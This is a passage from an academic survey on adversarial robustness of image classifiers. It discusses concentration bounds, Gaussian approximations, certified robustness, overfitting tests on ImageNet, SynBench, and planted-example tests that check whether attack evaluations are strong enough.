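The third theorem, by Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, is the most general. As Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) explain in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, it covers every family of distributions that concentrates about as strongly as a Gaussian as the dimension grows. For these distributions, any classifier with a noticeable clean error is vulnerable to changes that are small compared with the length of the input. The theorem assumes concentration directly, so whether it applies to photographs depends on how strongly their distribution concentrates, which researchers can try to measure.

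### Measuring concentration in photographs

One can measure concentration by searching for a set that contains a chosen share of images, say 5%, and has as few other images as possible within the attacker's budget. A classifier that was wrong on exactly that set would have a clean error of 5%, and its robust error would be the share of images in the set or within the budget of it. If the search finds a set with few neighbours, concentration doesn't force a high robust error.

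Mahloujifar and colleagues covered the dense clusters of images with boxes and used everything outside the boxes as the error set. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched among half-spaces instead, because these are optimal for a spherical Gaussian. They first tried both methods on Gaussian data, where the right answer is known. The table gives the robust error under ℓ∞ changes of the best set each method found.

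| Data | Budget | Required clean error | Boxes | Half-spaces | True minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian, 784 dimensions | 1 | 5% | 89.8% | 26.4% | 26.0% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1% | 7.2% | 1.8% | unknown |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5% | 18.1% | 6.3% | unknown |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5% | 28.8% | 7.3% | unknown |

The Gaussian row shows that the box method can greatly overestimate concentration, which photographs alone could not have revealed. It doesn't show that half-spaces are optimal for photographs, but any set the search finds still gives an upper limit on the robust error that concentration forces. A better search could therefore only lower the figures, apart from sampling error.

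On CIFAR-10, even the box method found a set with a much lower robust error than a trained network. The set's robust error was 29%, compared with 53% for an adversarially trained network from 2018 with the same clean error of 12.7%. On MNIST, the robust errors were close, at 8.3% for the set and 10.7% for the network, and Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that the network was near the limit. The half-space result for MNIST suggests that they were wrong because the box method's search was weaker.

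Today's networks are far from the limit. The most robust model in Bunzel's comparison has a clean error of 6.4% and a robust error of 24.7%, a difference of 18 points. In the half-space result for CIFAR-10, the error rises from 5.2% to 6.3%, so concentration can explain only about one of those 18 points. The relabelling study by Bartoldson and colleagues showed that some of the difference comes from attacked images that no longer fit their labels.

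### Why photographs escape the bound

Photographs vary much more in some directions than in others. Overall brightness, for example, differs greatly between photographs. If a classifier got only the darkest 5% of photographs wrong, an attacker who could change each pixel by at most 8/255 could lower a photograph's average brightness by at most 0.031, so only photographs already nearly as dark as that 5% would be at risk.

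Prescott and colleagues extended the isoperimetric inequality to Gaussians with unequal spreads. For ℓ2 changes, σ in the formula becomes the spread in the widest direction, which can remove the effect of high dimension. If the widest direction accounts for 10% of the total variance, its spread is √0.1, or about 32%, of a typical point's distance from the centre. A classifier with a clean error of 1% could then keep half of all points at least 2.33 times that spread from its errors. This is 74% of the typical distance, compared with 4.2% in a spherical cloud with 3,072 dimensions.

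Gilmer and colleagues found this effect in MNIST. A half-space along the widest direction that contained 1% of the digits was at an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from a digit. An ordinary convolutional network misclassified fewer digits, 0.7%, but the average distance to an error was only 1.3. A half-space along a narrow direction contained 0.01% of the digits and was on average 0.084 away. On real images, the distance to the nearest error can therefore depend much more on where a classifier's errors lie than on how many it makes.

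### Errors that no trained classifier would make

The classifiers behind these estimates are unrealistic, because no training method would produce one that recognises every photograph except the darkest. Zhang and Evans (2021) make this objection in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, using a mixture of two Gaussians in which a point's label depends on which side of the midline it falls. They prove that the error set with the fewest neighbours is a half-space at the far end of one Gaussian, where every point is easy to classify. A trained classifier is much more likely to make its mistakes near the midline.

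Where the errors lie makes little difference in the mixture itself. With centres 3σ from the midline, a clean error of 5% and an ℓ2 budget of σ, the robust error is 19.5% if the errors are at the far end of the mixture and 20.6% if they are next to the midline. The objection is more serious for photographs, because the direction with the widest spread may have little to do with the differences between classes.

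Zhang and Evans therefore restrict the search to images that people find hard to label. They give each image an uncertainty score, which is one, minus the share of people who choose the official label, plus the share who choose the most popular alternative. If 70% of people call a picture a cat and 30% call it a dog, and the official label is cat, the score is 0.6. On CIFAR-10, the images that trained models misclassified had much higher average scores than randomly selected images. Requiring the error set to have a similarly high average considerably lowered the estimated limit on robust accuracy.

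The new limit is more realistic, but it applies only to classifiers that make the same kind of errors as the best existing ones, because Zhang and Evans chose the required uncertainty to match those errors. A future classifier that makes different kinds of errors could exceed it. Their result supports the view that ambiguous images are a larger obstacle than concentration, but it doesn't show that robust image classification is impossible.

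*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a more recent work on the theory of deep learning, gives a similar assessment. It presents the sphere theorem as a warning about geometry that is unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by itself, partly because images may lie near a low-dimensional surface.

That surface is also the basis of the earlier explanation that classifiers do well on the surface but go wrong just beside it. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) emphasise how many directions lead away from the surface. On this explanation, high dimension makes robust training harder but doesn't make robustness impossible, and they prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier is robust if the training points cover the surface densely enough. This can't be the whole explanation, because on the spheres the attack found errors without leaving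 the surface.

### Matching means and covariances

Data without the geometry that the 2018 theorems assume can still behave like Gaussian data in other respects. A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of many pixel values. If no small group of pixels dominates the sum and the pixels are not too strongly dependent, the score is approximately Gaussian within each class, even when the pixels aren't. Its distribution then depends only on the class's mean and covariance, so replacing each class with a Gaussian cloud that has the same mean and covariance would barely change the classifier's error. Theorists call this Gaussian universality. Where it also holds during training, the Gaussian copy reproduces a simple model's learning curve, which shows how error falls as the training set grows.

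For a fixed linear classifier, the agreement extends to robust error. If scores are positive for correctly classified points, the best attack lowers every score by the same amount, and robust error is the share of points whose score is below that amount. Both clean and robust error therefore match if the whole distribution of scores matches. Matching clean error alone doesn't guarantee matching robust error, because clean error depends only on the share of scores below zero.

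Vilucchio and colleagues separate these steps for attacks that preserve the true label. Their condition for when such an attack exists on a linear classifier holds for any data. They assume Gaussian inputs only to calculate how often it is met. For weights of length 1 and an ℓ2 budget ε, the share of points with such an attack is

2Φ(ε sin θ / s) − 1,

where θ is the angle between the classifier's boundary and the true one, and s is the spread of the data along the weights. At an angle of 30° and a budget of 1, the share is 38% if s is 1 and 8% if s is 5. A Gaussian copy with the right covariance would preserve this difference, but a spherical cloud would not.

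A nonlinear classifier can use information that means and covariances leave out. Suppose that in one class every coordinate is +1 or −1 at random, and in the other every coordinate is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The classes are easy to separate because only the first consists entirely of +1s and −1s. But their Gaussian copies, which preserve only the mean and covariance, are identical, so no classifier could do better than guessing on them. Photographs contain much information of this kind. A Gaussian with the mean and covariance of a set of photographs produces cloudy patches of colour, without the sharp edges that a network can use to recognise an object.

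### The same clean error and a different robust error

The black-and-white model of Schmidt and colleagues shows that a Gaussian copy can preserve clean error without preserving any of the data's robustness properties. In an example with 900 coordinates, each coordinate is +1 or −1 and matches the pattern of its class with probability 55%. If we flip signs so that the pattern of the plus class is all +1, each coordinate in that class has mean 0.1 and variance 0.99. The Gaussian copy has independent coordinates with the same mean and variance.

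On both versions, adding up the coordinates gives an average score of 90 with a standard deviation of 29.8, so the clean error is 0.13%. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 can lower the score by 90, which reduces the average to 0.

| Data | Classifier | Clean error | Robust error at 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian copy | Sum of coordinates | 0.13% | 50% |
| Black and white | Sum of coordinates | 0.13% | 50% |
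| Black and white | Round to +1 or −1, then sum | 0.13% | 0.13% |

No classifier can do better than 50% on the Gaussian copy, because the attacker can move both centres to the same place, but rounding undoes the attack completely on the original data. A researcher who compared the two using linear classifiers would find that both errors matched, and might conclude that robustness was impossible on the original data.

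A deep network's robust error also depends on its answers to inputs that the data source never produces. So if networks had the same learning curve on photographs and on a Gaussian copy of them, that wouldn't show that they were equally robust. Testing this would require attacking networks trained on each kind of data and comparing the results.

### Gaussian features instead of Gaussian pixels

Researchers can also look for Gaussian structure in the features that a network computes from an image. In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (May 2026) used such features to build a classifier that gives each image a certificate, an ℓ2 distance within which no change to the image should alter the classifier's answer.

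The experiment started from FARE-4, an image encoder already made more robust through adversarial training. The encoder was frozen, and a few added layers were trained to turn each class into a roughly round Gaussian cloud in 128 dimensions. The mixture is therefore partly a product of this extra training, and doesn't show that photographs, or even FARE-4's original features, form Gaussian clouds.

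The classifier fits one Gaussian to each class and chooses the most probable class. Its certified distance in the space of features is

m / (c + √(c² + λm)),

where m is the lead of the best class over the runner-up, c measures how quickly that lead can shrink near the point, and λ corrects for differences in the shapes of the clouds. If all the clouds have the same shape, λ is zero. For two equal spherical clouds, the formula then gives exactly the distance from the point to the boundary.

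Emmanouilidis and colleagues convert this into a distance between images by dividing it by the encoder's local Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the encoder can stretch a small change to the image. If the encoder stretches changes at most tenfold, a certified distance of 2 in feature space protects against image changes of length up to 0.2. Well-separated Gaussian features therefore give little protection if a tiny change in the pixels can move an image's features from one Gaussian to another.

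On CIFAR-10, the reported clean accuracy is 90.1%, and the certified accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is 78.2%, compared with 60.2% for the best earlier method in the comparison. At a budget of 1, the advantage shrinks to one percentage point, 40.5% against 39.5%. On ImageNet, the certified accuracy at a budget of 1 is 45.7%, compared with 67.0% for a method based on diffusion models that takes about 13 times as long per image.

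The paper also proves a limit on how far certified accuracy can fall if the features are only approximately Gaussian. Certified accuracy on the real features is at most √(K/2) below its value for the fitted mixture, where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of features and the mixture, a measure of mismatch that is zero when the two are identical. A divergence of 0.02 could lower accuracy by 10 percentage points, and at 2 the bound allows a loss of 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. Small mismatches can add up over 128 dimensions. If the dimensions were independent and each contributed just 0.01, the total divergence would be 1.28 and the possible loss 80 points.

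Emmanouilidis and colleagues checked the fit with Mardia's test, which compares the asymmetry and tails of a sample with those of a Gaussian. Every class in both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet passed. This is reasonable evidence that the extra training worked, but the theorem requires a limit on K, which passing the test doesn't provide.

The certificates for individual images don't depend on K, because the formula for the certified distance follows from the shape of the classifier and holds for any data. One can therefore count certified test images without assuming that their features are Gaussian. But each certificate is valid only if the Lipschitz constant it uses is not too small. Emmanouilidis and colleagues estimate this constant with CLEVER, which extrapolates from slopes at sampled points near the image. If the sample misses the steepest direction, the estimate can be too low and the certified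 distance too long. The reported figures are therefore estimates of certified accuracy. Proving them would require a guaranteed upper limit on how much the encoder can stretch a change to each image.

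## Whether a method that works on synthetic data works on photographs

The overfitting test of Werpachowski and colleagues worked on their Gaussian mixture, where they knew the density. To use it on ImageNet, they had to replace the density with an assumption about photographs. The test found no sign that two well-known networks had overfitted the ImageNet test set, but it would probably have found none even if the networks had trained on those images.

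If a method succeeds on synthetic data, it can work when its assumptions hold, but photographs may not satisfy those assumptions. Failure is more informative, because a method meant to be valid for any data must also be valid for simple data. The most useful test so far that has a known answer and uses photographs alters a real image classifier so that adversarial examples certainly exist, then checks whether an attack finds them.

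### Shifting the frame

The attack on photographs moves the frame by up to five pixels horizontally and vertically, which gives 120 alternative framings. Werpachowski and colleagues assume that these are all equally likely.

Equal likelihood doesn't make the weight equal to 1, because the attack can send several framings to the same place. Suppose that the classifier gets image x wrong and the attack moves n neighbouring images to x. The attack leaves x itself alone, so the density at x after the attack is ρ(x) + nρ(x), and the weight is

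h(x) = ρ(x) / (ρ(x) + nρ(x)) = 1 / (1 + n).

An evaluator can count n without knowing ρ by running the classifier on the neighbouring framings. Every new mistake has at least one image moved to it, so its weight is at most 1/2.

The usual preparation of ImageNet photographs leaves room for these shifts. It scales the shorter side to 256 pixels and crops the central 224 by 224, so the crop can move 16 pixels in any direction without leaving the photograph. The attack shifts images by at most five pixels because counting n also requires room. An image may move five pixels to reach x, and another image that could also move to x may lie five pixels beyond x. To find where the attack sends that second image, the evaluator has to look another five pixels out, for a total of 15.

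When several shifts would cause a mistake, the attack picks the one on which the classifier is most confidently wrong. To see how the weights work out, suppose there are six framings in a row, the attack can shift the frame by up to two places, and the classifier gets only framings 3 and 4 wrong, with more confidence on 4. As before, T is a test image's contribution to the weighted estimate minus its contribution to the ordinary error.

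| Framing | Classifier | After the attack | Weight | T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | right | moves to 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | right | moves to 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | wrong | stays | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| 4 | wrong | stays | 1/4 | −3/4 |
| 5 | right | moves to 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 6 | right | moves to 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The weights add up to 2, the original number of mistakes, and the values of T add up to zero. A real test set contains only one framing of each photograph. If the model has memorised that framing, it will classify the photograph correctly, and T will be positive.

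### Centred images

Now suppose that the source produces only framing 2, because whoever made the collection centred every picture. The classifier is right on framing 2, so its true error is zero. The attack still moves the picture to framing 4, where the formula gives a weight of 1/4, so the estimated error is 25%. The correct weight is zero, since the source never produces framing 4.

A classifier that does worse on off-centre pictures would therefore tend to look overfitted on a centred dataset, even if it had never seen the test images. Werpachowski and colleagues therefore rule out MNIST, whose digits are centred, and CIFAR-10, which they regard as essentially centred. Losing CIFAR-10 is a considerable loss, because they use the rising accuracies on it to introduce the problem of overfitting.

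The people who collected ImageNet didn't impose strict rules on centring. Photographers tend to put their subject near the middle, but five pixels is only about 2% of the width of the frame. The assumption is plausible for ImageNet, although Werpachowski and colleagues argue for it without measurements.

### The ImageNet results

The two networks were VGG16 and ResNet-50, both standard convolutional designs. Werpachowski and colleagues first ran the test on training images, where it should detect dependence. Using all 1,271,167 training images, it rejected independence at a confidence level of 99.9994%. On the test set, the p-value was 0.96 for a single VGG16 network and 1 for 120 retrained ResNet-50 networks combined.

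These p-values give no evidence of overfitting, but Werpachowski and colleagues acknowledge that the test may be too weak to detect it at this sample size. When they ran the test on samples of training images about as large as the test set, it found no overfitting there either.

Because a new mistake never weighs more than 1/2, T lies between −1 and 1/2, which reduces the second term of the Bernstein bound by a quarter. The 99.9994% figure then implies that the two error estimates on the training set differed by about 0.0045 times the standard deviation of T. That standard deviation can't exceed 0.75, so the difference was at most about 0.35 percentage points. Detecting a difference that is the same fraction of the standard deviation takes roughly 400,000 images at the 5% level. With 50,000 images, the usual size of the ImageNet test set, the bound gives a p-value of 1.

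At this sample size, the formula gives a p-value of 1 for any difference up to about 1.5 standard errors, and 0.96 for one just above that. The p-value of 0.96 therefore isn't a sign of close agreement between the estimates. An ordinary two-sided test would give about 0.12 for the same difference.

The training-set result isn't a perfect control either. With more than a million images, a slight failure of the shift assumption could produce a difference as small as the one observed. On the mixture, researchers can rule this out by drawing a fresh sample of any size. Doing the same for ImageNet would take a million new photographs from the same source.

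The result also varied with how the attack chose among the shifts. Choosing the nearest shift that caused a mistake, or a random shift, did not reveal the dependence even with the whole training set. Werpachowski and colleagues picked the best rule by its results on training images. This slightly inflates the 99.9994% figure, but correcting for the four rules they tried would hardly change it.

They conclude that ImageNet classifiers have probably not overfitted the test set, and they may well be right. Their other reasons support this better than their test does. The test set is large, and until shortly before 2019, training on ImageNet was so expensive that researchers had tried relatively few designs. Other studies from that time also found no overfitting.

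### Gaussian samples in image models

*SynBench* does the reverse, feeding Gaussian data into networks already trained on photographs. *What Would Gauss Say About Representations?* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares the resulting scores with performance on real tasks.

The two classes have spherical noise with standard deviation 1, and each centre is a distance s from the midpoint between them, where s ranges from 0.1 to 5 in steps of 0.1. The best possible accuracy, Φ(s), rises from just above chance to almost 100% over this range. The difference between the centres is spread evenly over all the colour values. The samples look like coloured static, with one class very slightly brighter than the other. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so even at s = 5 the mean of each value is only 0.013 from the midpoint.

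For the original data, the method calculates how far correctly classified points lie from the best boundary, relative to the distance of their class centre. The average is

1 + φ(s) / (s Φ(s)),

where φ is the standard Gaussian density. At s = 1 this is 1.29, and at s = 3 it is almost exactly 1. The method then fits Gaussians to the network's features for the same samples, finds the best robust linear rule for those, and measures its accuracy and relative distances. It drops the levels of s at which accuracy is below a threshold, plots the average distance against the threshold, and does the same for the original data. The score is the ratio of the areas under the two curves for thresholds from 70% upwards. A score near 1 means that the features keep nearly all of the original robustness and accuracy. A score of 0 means that accuracy never passed 70%.

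The table gives the scores from 32,768 synthetic samples, next to average accuracy on 27 real image tasks.

| Network | Score | Average real accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-101 | 0.87 | 75.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.81 | 75.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.59 | 74.3% |
| ViT-L/16 | 0.58 | 75.5% |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.02 | 72.6% |

The correlation between the score and average accuracy is 0.92, but five networks are too few to establish it. Ko and colleagues give a 90% confidence interval from 0.40 to 0.99, and without ViT-B/32 the correlation falls to 0.48. Adding four networks of another design provided better evidence, with a correlation of 0.88 and a narrower interval from 0.61 to 0.97. However, an ordinary measure of classifier performance on the same Gaussian samples predicted real accuracy equally well at the largest sample size. The comparison with the optimum helped mainly when there were fewer samples.

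For individual tasks, the correlation ranged from −0.64 on a flower dataset to 0.96 on recognising countries. It was negative on seven of the 27 tasks, including CIFAR-10. Ko and colleagues reply that the tasks rank networks differently, so no single score could match every ranking. That is true, but it doesn't help someone choosing a network for one task.

The score's record on robustness is also mixed. Across networks, its correlation with resistance to attack on CIFAR-10 was 0.74 to 0.84. But in the original 2022 experiments, ViT-B/16 scored higher than ViT-B/32 (0.33 versus 0) and was much easier to fool. AutoAttack succeeded on 80.1% of images against ViT-B/16 and 58.5% against ViT-B/32.

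On plain static, ViT-B/16 also scored higher than the larger ViT-L/16, with 0.33 against 0.26 from a smaller sample. On CIFAR-10, ViT-L/16 did better, with 98.0% clean and 57.0% robust accuracy, compared with 95.0% and 32.1% for ViT-B/16. Ko and colleagues then made the static slightly more like a photograph by correlating each pixel with its neighbours. The two networks now tied at 0.18 under the most accurate rule, and ViT-L/16 led under the robust rules. The ranking therefore depends on how the noise is structured. But Ko and colleagues made this change after seeing which network did better on real images, so the corrected ranking isn't independent evidence that the method works.

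A more practical use of the score is to choose a perturbation budget for adversarially training a new last layer on top of a fixed network. On TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the budget with the highest score gave or tied for the largest gain in robust accuracy on three of four networks. The gains were 2.0 to 6.6 percentage points. On the fourth and smallest network, the largest gain came at a budget where the score was zero.

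### Planting adversarial examples

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes a test that keeps the photographs and most of the real classifier, but ensures that an adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget. An attack that can't find it is too weak to support a claim of robustness.

For each photograph, their test goes through these steps:

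1. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last.
2. Make randomly altered copies of the photograph, some well inside the perturbation budget and some exactly at its limit.
3. Train a new last layer to give one answer for the photograph and the inner copies, and another answer for the copies at the limit. Skip the photograph if the layer can't separate them perfectly.
4. Run the attack from the original evaluation on this new classifier.

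Every copy at the limit is an adversarial example by construction. The artificial task sets the right answer in advance, so nobody has to judge whether the alteration changed what the photograph shows.

The score is the share of photographs on which the attack finds an adversarial example, and an attack needs at least 0.95 to pass. Zimmermann and colleagues also run a random search with about as many tries as the attack. If the random search does nearly as well, the planted examples are too easy to find, and passing is only weak evidence that the attack is strong.

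The evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed the test. One attack scored 0.04, meaning it missed the planted examples on 96% of photographs, because a bug let some of the network's internal settings change during the attack. With the bug fixed and 75 attack steps instead of 20, the attack scored 1.0, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from the published 60.15% to at most 1%.

Another defence used a detector to reject suspicious images, but the original attack did not target the detector. An attack on both the classifier and the detector lowered robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

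The figure of 11 out of 13 measures how often the test catches a flawed evaluation, not the share of all published evaluations that are too weak. Other researchers had already broken 11 of these defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two, so all 13 original evaluations were flawed.

The test passed two evaluations that it should have failed. In one, the attack worked, but the evaluators had set it to move images away from the classifier's answer instead of the true label. On images that the classifier already got wrong, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The planted task can't reveal this error, because the new classifier labels every photograph correctly before the attack. In the other, random search found the planted examples more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues couldn't make the task harder.

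The evaluator can make the test harder by moving the new boundary closer to the planted examples, which leaves a smaller target. On one defence, three attacks had measured robust accuracies of 32.3%, 8.2% and 0.7%. As the target shrank, the two weaker attacks succeeded less often, while the strongest still succeeded every time. An easy version of the test would have hidden this difference. If the target is too small, though, even an attack that works well on the original network may fail. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack nearly always succeeds, then comparing the attack with random search.

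### A record of overstated robustness

Weak evaluations have been common even among researchers who knew about the problem. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined 13 defences from three leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly all of the original evaluations had included adaptive attacks, which are designed for the defence being tested. Stronger attacks lowered the accuracy of all 13, in most cases to that of an undefended or baseline model.

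Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas, so the sample wasn't random, and at least five of the defences are also among the 13 that Zimmermann and colleagues tested. But Tramèr and colleagues didn't choose defences for being easy to break, and they report every one they chose.

One of the defences keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which values are kept, and the resulting jump in the output causes gradient masking. Some other defences were reported to be more robust when combined with adversarial training, but the combination was often less robust than adversarial training alone. If the attack used in training can't reliably find adversarial examples, the network doesn't learn to resist them.

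The share of defences evaluated with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. The attacks that broke the 13 defences used only known techniques and were simpler than those in the original evaluations. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each has to fit the defence it tests.

Researchers nevertheless rely heavily on AutoAttack, an automated tool. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) calls it the de facto standard, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench. But on two of the defences studied by Zimmermann and colleagues, individual attacks from AutoAttack's collection greatly reduced the measured robustness yet failed to find enough of the planted examples. Those defences may therefore have been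 even weaker than the new measurements indicated.

Cinà and colleagues built a benchmark, AttackBench, to make the choice of attack more systematic. It runs different implementations of gradient attacks under the same conditions and ranks them by how close they come to the best result. This can help researchers spot a badly written attack, but it doesn't give them a new attack for a defence that works in a new way.

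In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write that robustness to small perturbations is still largely unsolved and that many evaluations of defences lack rigour. They expect the problem to be worse for language models. An image classifier's answer is right or wrong, whereas evaluators of a language model often have to decide whether text is harmful, and they commonly leave that decision to another language model. A planted-example test for language models would first need an agreed definition of success.

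### What a pass or a failure can establish

A general method comes with a claim that its answer will be right if the data satisfy certain conditions. Researchers can test this claim by building a Gaussian mixture that satisfies the conditions and for which they know the answer. If the method gets it wrong, either the claim is false or the code has a mistake, and in both cases the method's results on photographs are in doubt. The box method for measuring concentration failed this test on Gaussian data.

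Even if a method gets the right answer on synthetic data, its use on photographs depends on whether photographs satisfy the method's conditions and whether researchers apply the same method to them. Werpachowski and colleagues changed both the attack and the formula for the weight between the mixture and ImageNet. Their synthetic results support the general theory of importance weights, but they didn't test the ImageNet formula, 1/(1 + n), on synthetic data.

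Failure on synthetic data is weaker evidence against a trained network than against a method of measurement. ViT-B/32 scored almost zero on Gaussian static, yet with a new last layer it classified 92.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. It had learned from photographs, and doing well on photographs doesn't require detecting faint differences in the brightness of static.

An attack that fails a planted-example test may still be useful, because the adversarial examples it finds are valid. Four of the stronger attacks that Zimmermann and colleagues examined failed the test, although they had broken the defences they were aimed at. An attack's quality becomes critical only when the attack finds nothing and someone takes that as evidence of robustness.

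The planted-example test has a known answer, as a Gaussian mixture does, but is much closer to the real case because the attack has to work through the same layers and start from the same photographs. However, the test adds its examples to an altered classifier, so an attack that finds them all could still miss other adversarial examples in the original classifier.

Researchers could check the ImageNet version of the overfitting test in a similar way. They could generate large synthetic images, crop each one at a random position, and train classifiers on a known share of the test crops. If every position is equally likely, 1/(1 + n) is the correct weight, and the experiment would show how many images the test needs to detect each degree of overfitting. They could then make central crops gradually more common and record when the test starts to flag classifiers as overfitted even though they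 were not trained on the test images.
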